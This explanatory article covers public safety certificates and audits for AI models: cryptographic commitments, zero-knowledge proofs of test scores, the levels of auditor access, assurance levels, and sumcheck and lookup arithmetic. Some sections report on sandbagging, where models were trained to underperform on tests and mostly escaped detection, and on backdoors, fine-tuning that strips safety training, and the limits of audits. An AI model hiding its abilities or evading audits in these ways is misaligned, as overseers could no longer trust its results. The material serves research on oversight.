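# Public Safety Certificates for AI Models and What Auditors Can Verify Without Access to the Model

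## What a safety certificate for an AI model is

A safety certificate for an AI model is a public statement that the model meets a stated safety requirement, written for people who cannot inspect the model. They need a reason to believe it, which may be a mathematical proof that anyone can check, a signed message from a computer chip about the code that ran on it, or the word of an independent auditor who saw more than the public can.

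Demand for safety certificates exists because users, insurers, investors and governments want evidence that a model is safe, but most of that evidence is held by the provider, the company that holds the model and wants it certified, which would rather not share it. Outsiders also have good reason not to trust published test scores. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest provider can make up the results, and that even a provider that tested honestly has a motive to serve customers a cheaper model than the one it tested.

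Much of the secrecy is reasonable. The most closely guarded part of a model is usually its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. A thief who copies the files containing the weights has the model without paying to train it, and without the safeguards that the provider runs around it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights against tampering and theft. Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that increasingly treat both weights and training data as trade secrets, and that cannot release some data, such as medical records, at all.

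Publishing a detailed account of how a model's safeguards work can also enable misuse, because it shows people how to break them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. California's law lets a developer redact parts of its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

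Developers can use a legitimate reason for secrecy as an excuse to hide unfavorable information. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse justifiable, but warns that these concerns can give developers an incentive to evade scrutiny. An outside reader can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a recipe for nerve gas or an embarrassing test result.

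### Five pieces

A provider that keeps its model private might announce that the model complies with at most 1% of harmful requests of a stated kind, such as requests for help making illegal drugs. To turn this announcement into a certificate, the provider needs five things: a claim, evidence for it, a link to one particular model, an issuer, and a period for which the certificate is valid.

The claim has to be definite enough to turn out false. Brundage and colleagues built their 2020 report around "verifiable claims", which they define as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear. "Our model is safe" does not qualify. The 1% claim does, once somebody has settled three details: the audit set (the test requests on which the model is judged), the rule for grading the answers, and the threshold, which here is the 1%. Suppose the audit set holds *n* requests,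 and let *g* be 1 for each answer that the grader counts as compliance and 0 for every other answer. The claim is then

(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n* ≤ 0.01.

With 2,000 requests, the model may comply with twenty of them and still pass.

Evidence is whatever gives an outsider reason to believe the inequality is true. A table of scores on the provider's website is weak evidence, because anyone can type one without running a model. A proof of the computation is much stronger, and so is a report from a competent auditor who ran the test.

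The link matters because a provider may have dozens of versions of a model, and a good result for one doesn't help a customer who gets another. The simplest link is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. South and colleagues attach the hash of the weights, H(W), to each proven result, so anyone can check whether two results came from the same weights.

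A commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden object so that nobody can swap it later. The provider computes com = Commit(W; ρ) from the weights W and a fresh random number ρ, and publishes only com. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) requires the commitment to be *hiding*, meaning that com leaks nothing about W, and *binding*, meaning that the provider cannot feasibly pass off other weights as the ones behind com. The random number is needed for hiding. If a provider's secret model were really a free public one under a new name, and the provider published a bare hash of it, anybody could hash the public file and see that the two matched. Mixing in ρ prevents that comparison. A commitment alone does not show that a model is good, because a provider can commit to any model.

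The issuer is whoever vouches for the certificate. The provider can issue a mathematical proof itself, because checking the proof gives the same result no matter who sends it. An auditor may still sign the commitment to record that this is the model that passed. The credibility of a written conclusion depends almost entirely on who issues it, so a provider that issues its own is again asking people to trust it.

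A certificate needs a period of validity because the provider keeps changing its product, even though a proof about a fixed set of weights stays true forever. Brundage and colleagues, writing about audits in 2026, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust the model and the software around it. They want audit findings to state explicit conditions and to expire automatically when one of them fails. For the 1% claim, a suitable condition might be "until the provider changes the weights or the model's standing instructions".

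### What the 1% claim covers

Most readers will want to get more out of the claim than is in it.

| | What a reader would like to conclude | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Any request of this kind, including ones that an attacker words cleverly | The requests in the audit set |
| Compliance | Any answer that would help someone do harm | Answers that the chosen grader marks as compliant |
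| Model | The product, however a customer reaches it | One set of weights, with the instructions and settings of the test |
| Time | From now on | The test itself |
| Danger | The model is safe to release | A rate for one kind of request, with no measure of how bad the worst answer is |

The first row describes a known weak point of the mathematical approach. Luck and colleagues observe that most security definitions in the field cover behaviour on one fixed audit set and guarantee nothing about new data, even from the same source.

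Published figures for a real model show how much the other rows matter. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the long technical document released with the model) reports a "harmless response rate", which is the share of harmful test requests to which the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. The requests span 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer website claude.ai, where the model runs with instructions from Anthropic. The same weights therefore failed on 5.33% of requests in the first setting and 0.47% in the second. A provider with these results could truthfully certify that its model meets a 1% limit, based on the website figure, even though the failure rate through the programming interface is about five times that limit.

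The failure rate also depends on the grader. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively to catch a wider range of possible failures. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained in some detail how to make an injection safer. Many answers of this type discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a lower failure rate from the same answers. Both figures also exclude the extra safeguards in Anthropic's live products, such as real-time monitoring, so the complete product may well do better than either. A certificate for the 1% claim therefore has to specify the grader and the test conditions as strictly as the weights, so that the provider can't pick whichever combination passes.

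### Whom the reader has to trust

Certificates fall into two broad kinds, and the difference lies in whom the reader has to believe.

A cryptographic certificate is a public statement about a model with a proof or signature that anyone can check mathematically. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, but the company does not want to show it to anyone. The company therefore publishes a commitment to the model and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. Here, the statement is that the committed model reaches the required accuracy on the auditor's test data. A customer can later ask the company to prove that a particular decision came from the same committed model. Nobody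 has to take the company's word, but they do have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. They also have to trust that somebody chose a sensible test, since that is a judgement mathematics cannot check.

A summary certificate is a public conclusion, seal or short report from an auditor who saw more than is published. Many industries use them. Investors, for example, rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's books without seeing the books. Anthropic has already published something close to one for AI in the Fable 5.1 system card, which includes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR looked at whether the model could automate AI research. It worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and it had ten business days to run a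 few tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects that last several weeks. A footnote mentions another source of information that METR could not disclose.

A reader of that assessment has to trust METR and, because so much of the material came from Anthropic, to some extent Anthropic as well. METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the assessment does not certify that Anthropic stayed within its own limits.

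The literature does not use the term "certification" consistently. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, a 2026 paper on proofs about how models were trained, reserves "auditing" for cases where the provider trusts the checker with its training data, and "certification" for cases where the two sides distrust each other. By those definitions, METR's assessment would be closer to auditing. The distinction is still useful because it shows the purpose of cryptographic certificates, which are meant to work when the provider will not give anyone access.

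Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think a trusted third party is rarely practical, because it would need rare expertise, very strong security and access to the trade secrets. They argue that in many cases no candidate is trusted by both the provider and its users. Brundage and colleagues answer, in effect, that companies routinely share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. The METR arrangement supports the second view, at least for a provider that wants to cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence about a provider that does not.

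### Where the idea came from

The cryptographic kind grew out of work on government decisions. Kroll's 2015 Princeton dissertation, *Accountable Algorithms*, begins with programs that count votes, pick taxpayers for audits and select air travellers for extra searches. These programs are often secret, so people who suspect a mistake have little recourse, and overseers struggle to confirm that the decisions follow an acceptable policy. Kroll proposed that an agency publish a commitment to its decision rule in advance, then prove for each case that it had applied that rule, without revealing the rule. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues took up the wider problem for AI developers. They argued that ethics principles were not enough because outsiders could not tell whether a company kept to them. Their recommendations included work on third-party auditing and secure hardware. They also used "verify"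 more loosely than a cryptographer would, to cover evidence that makes a claim more or less likely.

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove what a neural network computes, including its accuracy on a test set, without revealing its weights. By 2022 these proofs had moved beyond toy networks to real-world ones, but most were built for one type of model. In 2024 South and colleagues presented what they call the first end-to-end system for proving test results on arbitrary models with private weights. They demonstrated it on small models, including a classifier of handwritten digits and a small GPT-2-style language model. A couple of months later, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved that a set of hidden weights came from training on a committed dataset. They did this for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, at costs as low as $108 and $10 respectively.

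Safety in the sense of the 1% claim is a recent addition to certification schemes. The nine schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed in 2026 cover accuracy, fairness and differential privacy (a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data), but not whether a model refuses harmful requests. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, includes safety among the properties an auditor can test. The provider commits to a language model, the auditor then picks the test sequences, and the provider proves the result. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. That time covers running the model over the auditor's sequences. Testing the 1% claim takes more work, because the model has to write full answers and a person or program has to grade them.

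## What an auditor has to check, and what access each check takes

A proof of the 1% claim would establish how one model did on one set of requests, but an auditor needs to know more than that to say whether a provider handles its models safely.

An auditor needs to know what the model can do when somebody pushes it hard. A model that is poor at finding software flaws when first asked may do much better after a skilled person has spent a week refining the request, or after a little extra training. The auditor also needs to know how the model behaves in ordinary use and whether the safeguards work, including the model's own refusals and the filters and monitoring around it.

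An auditor also has to check whether the provider ran its internal tests the way it describes them, and whether it published every result or only the good ones. Other checks cover what the provider's staff do with unreleased models and whether the provider follows its own rules, for example by delaying a launch when a test goes badly.

Anyone with an account can begin to answer the question about ordinary use. The questions about the provider depend on records only the company has, and an auditor who can't see them has to rely on the provider's claims.

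### Kinds of access

Software testers have long distinguished between testing a program from the outside and reading its code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted this distinction to AI models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. With it, the auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand and search for new attacks by trial and error.

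Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. An auditor can use these probabilities to tell a firm refusal from one the model nearly did not give, even when the two look identical as text.

White-box access means an auditor can run the model and inspect its weights and internal activity. It includes access to gradients, which show how the output would change if each internal number moved slightly. An auditor can use them to calculate, rather than guess, which change to a request is most likely to stop the model from refusing it. White-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

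Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the weights, for instance through a restricted interface, but cannot copy them. In their list of auditing techniques, it permits everything that full white-box access does except copying. A provider that fears theft therefore has more reason to control how an auditor works with the weights than to refuse access altogether.

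Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training records, source code, internal test results and conversations with staff. Neither this nor white-box access can replace the other. An auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot tell from them which tests the company ran or which ones it left out of its report.

The table below matches each audit question to the least access an auditor needs for a usable answer, assuming the provider is not actively deceiving the auditor. The matches follow from the techniques Casper and colleagues list and the access Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits of different depths.

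| Question | Least access that can answer it | What goes wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do when pushed hard? | Fine-tuning, on a version of the model without its safeguards | The auditor misses abilities that only skilled work or extra training brings out |
| How does it behave in ordinary use? | Black-box access to the product as customers get it, with details of how customers use it | The results describe the auditor's requests and not the customers' |
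| Do the safeguards work? | Black-box access with the ability to switch each safeguard off | The auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stepped in |
| Did the provider run its tests as described? | Test logs, and enough access to the model to repeat a sample of the tests | The auditor takes the description on trust |
| Did the provider select its results? | Records of all the tests, including the unpublished ones | A true result may be the best of many |
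| What happens in internal deployment? | A list of internal models, records of computing use, and staff interviews | The auditor may never learn that a model exists |
| Does the organisation follow its own rules? | Release checklists, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | The auditor can only compare one document with another |

The last four questions require outside-the-box access. A zero-knowledge proof of a test score can replace some of that access, but it does not show how many other tests the provider ran before choosing which score to prove.

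### Whether queries are enough

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access and brief documentation. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the European Union's AI law, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

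A query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can show that a model has none, unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they choose the ones that seem relevant. This works badly for failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone has trained into the model). A provider that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

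The evidence that white-box methods do better comes mostly from research on attacks. With image classifiers, attacks that use gradients are much more effective than unguided searches. Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly but cannot make a similarly small change to a word. Even so, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, were first developed as white-box attacks on openly available models. An auditor without the weights can therefore sometimes use a white-box attack developed on another model, though this is less direct than using the weights of the model being audited.

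Research on fine-tuning bears more directly on safety claims. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training a language model on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety measures. The model already had the harmful abilities before this training. An auditor who could only ask it questions would have seen refusals and might have concluded that it lacked those abilities.

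Casper and colleagues also hope for more from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity means. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users whatever each wants to hear. Queries can only produce examples of the model doing this or not doing it. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished the two kinds of user would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to them. This is a thought experiment, and they acknowledge that the methods for carrying it out are imperfect.

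Outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data, can reveal problems that questioning a model probably could not. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query the model, should be the minimum for any audit, for several reasons. If a model produces a harmful answer, nobody can dispute that the model produced it, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The provider does not have to reveal its algorithms or data. The same test still works after the provider rebuilds its training process, so auditors can use it on many companies' models and repeat it cheaply. They can also run it before release, on situations that have not yet come up.

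Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which keeps a starting assumption until the data make it too implausible. They compare this assumption to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption matters a lot for a claim like the 1% one. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 requests at random from a much larger pool to test whether the model's failure rate over the whole pool exceeds 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption.

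- If the auditor presumes that the model is within the limit, it takes at least 29 failures to overturn that.
- If the auditor presumes that the model is over the limit, the model has to fail at most 12 times to pass.

A model with 20 failures would pass under the presumption of compliance and fail under the presumption of a breach. Once the auditor has settled the presumption and the acceptable risk of error, they can calculate how much evidence to collect. But the calculation only covers requests drawn at random from the pool, and attackers do not choose their requests at random.

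Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, because auditors cannot use it to learn what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors will often need grey-box access or other information as well. Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access audits require. They think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that many companies can use cannot be tailored to the details of each system.

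The two papers address different cases. Cen and Alur's case study is a New York City law that requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor can learn a good deal about bias by feeding a tool many applications and comparing how different groups fare, because the harm lies in the overall rates. Casper and colleagues would reply that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Averages are less useful for auditing a model that might help somebody build a weapon, because they reveal little about rare failures, and one such failure could do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones. For the seven questions in the table, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument, especially on the need for outside-the-box access. Their argument for white-box access was still largely a prediction in 2024, since they had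 no experiment in which auditors examined the same models with different kinds of access.

### What deeper access has turned up

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse than they could on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

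The auditing team first spent up to 160 person-hours using queries and probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It classified only one of five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

White-box access did poorly here as a way of catching a dishonest model, but training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. The training did not reliably identify them because it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify sandbagging, since the score after training is the one that counts, but there is still no dependable test for whether the provider rigged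 the model.

Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models, and only one auditing team, to estimate general detection rates. They also suspect that abilities hidden by deliberate training are easier to recover than abilities a model hides without being trained to.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on outside-the-box access to unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents.

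The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the introduction to the key question described it as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought that this wording might have led people to understate what the model could do.

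Five of the 16 participants had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic had disclosed this and explained that the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the unpublished details that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

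Querying Opus 4.6 would not have revealed any of this. The unpublished documents showed that Anthropic's argument was weak, but METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had been using it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could veto publication, but the review appeared without redactions.

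### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees only an auditor's conclusion can't tell whether it rests on three weeks of queries or three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Each level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, tied to how much the auditor could see. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty". They estimated the readiness dates in January 2026, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments would begin soon afterwards.

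| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
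| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
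| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. For example, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. This is the lowest level at which an auditor can say much about whether the company ran its tests as described, reported its results selectively or followed its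 own rules.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for honest mistakes and carelessness, and they are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address deliberate deception. At these levels, an auditor could also expect to find a major training run or an internal model that the company had not disclosed. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. They think AAL-4 may be necessary for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

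This scheme uses cryptographic tools only near the top. AAL-3 includes cryptographic records of how the company trained its models, and AAL-4 adds attestation, in which chips sign records of what ran on them. At both levels the auditor already has extensive access to the company, and the cryptography is meant to catch lies the auditor could still miss. Brundage and colleagues therefore use these tools in addition to access, whereas the designers of cryptographic certificates mostly hope to use them instead of access.

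They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the leading ones. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

The 2026 METR reviews seem to belong at the same level. The one on automated research relied on documents, summaries and answers from Anthropic, and the assessment in the Claude Fable 5.1 system card mostly did too. The date Brundage and colleagues expected for AAL-2 has passed, and it is unclear whether any audit has reached that level.

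### Abstraction error

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

A company may have many models besides its best-known one, including early versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known model is well controlled while the company is also running a riskier one.

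A model's behaviour also depends on the system around it. A company can change the risk without changing the weights by giving the model a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. After such a change, an earlier audit may no longer describe the system in use.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside software that has it carry out a long series of steps, each of which looks harmless. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying abilities.

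A company may leave its internal systems poorly guarded even if it protects its public service well. A thief who copies the weights from those systems can run the model without the public service's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Their remedy is to make the whole company the subject of the audit and have auditors list the assumptions under which the part they examined represents the rest. They admit this is hard to achieve, and it sacrifices some of the low cost and uniformity that Cen and Alur value in black-box tests.

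Cryptographic certificates are especially prone to abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is easiest to examine instead of what carries the most risk. A zero-knowledge proof can cover a test score on a fixed set of weights, which is very easy to examine, but not the habits of a company's staff. A provider could hold a valid certificate for the 1% claim on its public model while its engineers worked every day with a more capable internal version that had not been trained to refuse anything.

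## Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

To prove a test score without revealing the model, a provider has to rewrite the model's computation as equations that an outsider can check. *zkLLMPoT* is a useful example because it was built for audits of language models.

1. The auditor fixes an objective, which is a formula *L* that turns the model's output into one number, and the range of values that counts as a pass. The provider writes out the model's design and the objective as a fixed list of arithmetic operations.
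2. The provider commits to the weights *W*.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts *S* and sends them to the provider, which can no longer adjust the model to suit them.
4. The provider runs the model on the texts, which gives a value *v*, and commits to the numbers that each layer of the model produced along the way.
5. Starting at the output and working back to the input, the provider proves that each layer's numbers follow from the previous layer's numbers and the committed weights.
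6. The auditor checks that these proofs link up into a single run of the model, and accepts if *v* is in the passing range.

The proof establishes one equation,

*v* = *L*(*f*_W(*S*)),

where *f*_W is the model running with weights *W*. The auditor knows the model's design, the formula, the texts and the value, but not the weights or the numbers inside the layers.

A proof system needs three properties here. *Completeness* means that a provider with a true result can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts. *Soundness* means that a provider with a false result has only a negligible chance of doing so, however far it departs from the procedure. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* puts this guarantee at about 127 bits, so cheating would take on the order of 2¹²⁷ computing steps, more than any computer could carry out. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing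 about the hidden numbers except that the equation holds. The auditor still learns something about the model from the score itself, as they would from an answer to an ordinary query.

### Turning a model into equations

Computers normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a model's results therefore change with the software routine and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs one correct answer, so the provider makes a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. The certified score belongs to that copy, which can behave a little differently from the original.

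The equations also use a finite number system, in which counting wraps round to zero when it reaches a prime number *p*, like the hours on a clock. If *p* is 7, then 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 is two sevens plus one. Someone could cheat by proving an equation that holds only after wrapping.

One defence against wrapping is to use a prime larger than any number in the model. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, uses a prime about 77 digits long, but arithmetic on numbers that long is slow. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, so that each number fits in a single unit of computer memory. A single entry in one of the model's calculations can reach about 500 million, which is uncomfortably close to that prime, so Solberg attaches proven bounds to every equation to keep both sides from wrapping.

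### Matrix products

Most of the time it takes to run a language model goes to multiplying matrices. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a dot product, which is calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the dot product of *a* = (3, 5) and *b* = (2, 4) is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. An auditor could check a dot product by repeating the calculation, but the lists in a real model are long and the provider wants to keep them secret.

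The *sumcheck* protocol, which cryptographers have used since the early 1990s, gets around this. Draw a straight line for each list that passes through the first entry at *X* = 0 and the second at *X* = 1. The lines here are *a*(*X*) = 3 + 2*X* and *b*(*X*) = 2 + 2*X*. Their product is

*g*(*X*) = (3 + 2*X*)(2 + 2*X*) = 6 + 10*X* + 4*X*²,

and *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, the dot product.

The provider sends *g* to the auditor, who checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed result. The auditor then picks a random number, say 10, and asks for the height of each line at that point. The heights are 23 and 22, and their product is 506, which matches *g*(10).

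If the provider had claimed 27, it would have had to send a different quadratic, *h*, with *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 27. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the false claim passes only if the auditor happens to pick one of those points. If the auditor picks from *p* numbers, the chance of this is at most 2/*p*. That chance would be too high with a prime of 2.1 billion, so Solberg draws the random numbers for this step from a larger system with about 2¹²⁴ members.

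Each round uses a random number to merge each pair of neighbouring entries into one, so a list of 1,024 entries shrinks to a single entry in ten rounds. The auditor then needs only one value from each list, and the provider can use the commitment to prove that value without revealing the rest. To check a whole matrix product, the auditor first combines the rows and columns using random multipliers, so that one dot product tests every entry. Zero-knowledge versions also add random masks to the messages, which would otherwise leak information about the lists.

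Proving a matrix product with sumcheck takes little computation beyond the multiplication itself. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications, and the proof adds only about *n*² more.

If the auditor picks the random numbers in a live exchange, nobody else has reason to trust the outcome, because the two sides could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the provider instead computes each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The provider cannot force the hash to take a value that suits it, and any reader can recompute the hash.

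### Lookup tables and the cost of attention

Some steps in a model are not sums or products. The most important is softmax, which the model uses to decide how much attention each token (a word or part of a word) gives to the tokens before it. Softmax uses exponentials, which are hard to write as equations in whole numbers, so the designers publish a table that lists every allowed input with its output. The provider then proves that each input-output pair in its run appears in the table.

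Let *a*₁ … *a*_N be the pairs that the model used, each packed into one number, and *t*₁ … *t*_M the rows of the table. The provider states how often it used each row, *m*₁ … *m*_M, and proves that

1/(*Z* − *a*₁) + … + 1/(*Z* − *a*_N) = *m*₁/(*Z* − *t*₁) + … + *m*_M/(*Z* − *t*_M)

for a random number *Z*. A pair that is missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. There is one loophole: a false pair that occurs exactly *p* times disappears, because *p* counts as zero. A 32-billion-weight model reading 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most about a billion, too few for the trick to work.

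Tables need not be enormous. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time and links the layers with commitments. It uses 16-bit tables, which have 65,536 possible inputs, and they barely changed how well the model predicted text. But the paper measures complete blocks only up to 128 numbers wide, and its figures for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, are projections.

Lookups take more work to prove than matrix products because the provider has to commit to each lookup's result. Attention needs especially many lookups. In every layer, a model with 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) reading 512 tokens compares 32 × 512 × 512, or about 8.4 million, pairs of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* shows the effect in its breakdown for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

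| Part of the model | Share of the proving work |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
| Matrix products that compute attention scores | 4.6–10.3 seconds |
| All other large matrix products | 4.1–6.0 seconds |
| Activation functions (lookups) | 3.0–5.0 seconds |
| Normalisation (lookups) | 2.6–3.1 seconds |
| Total for a 512-token text | 41–59 seconds |

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of token pairs in attention but only doubles the work in the rest of the model. Proofs for long texts therefore require disproportionately more computation.

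### Which scores a provider can prove

The default objective in *zkLLMPoT* measures how well the model predicts a text. For a text of tokens *x*₁ … *x*_n, it is

*L* = −Σ log P(*x*_{i+1} | *x*₁ … *x*_i),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Dividing *L* by the number of predicted tokens and taking the exponential gives the model's *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

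Tests of other properties use the same proof with a different last step. An auditor can test fairness by comparing the loss on texts about two groups of people. The auditor can also check whether the loss on a private document is unusually low, which would suggest that the model memorised it. To test safety, the auditor can measure the loss on a set of refusals or toxic passages, or apply a public scoring formula to the model's raw output. The model's final layer, where the scoring happens, accounts for at most 1.5% of the proving time.

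For the safety objective, an auditor might pair each harmful request with a polite refusal and require the model to assign the refusal a high probability. This test takes little compute because the model only processes text that somebody else wrote. Passing it doesn't establish the 1% claim, which is about answers the model writes itself. A model could assign a stock refusal a fairly high probability and still write something harmful.

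For the 1% claim, the provider would have to prove that the model itself wrote each answer. This takes less work than proving the tokens one at a time, because once an answer exists, the provider can run the request and answer through the model in a single pass and prove all the answer's tokens together.

### How long a test would take

*zkLLMPoT* needs 131 seconds for a single 512-token text at 13 billion weights. The provider also has to commit to the weights once, which takes about half an hour for a model this size at the reported rate. The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes.

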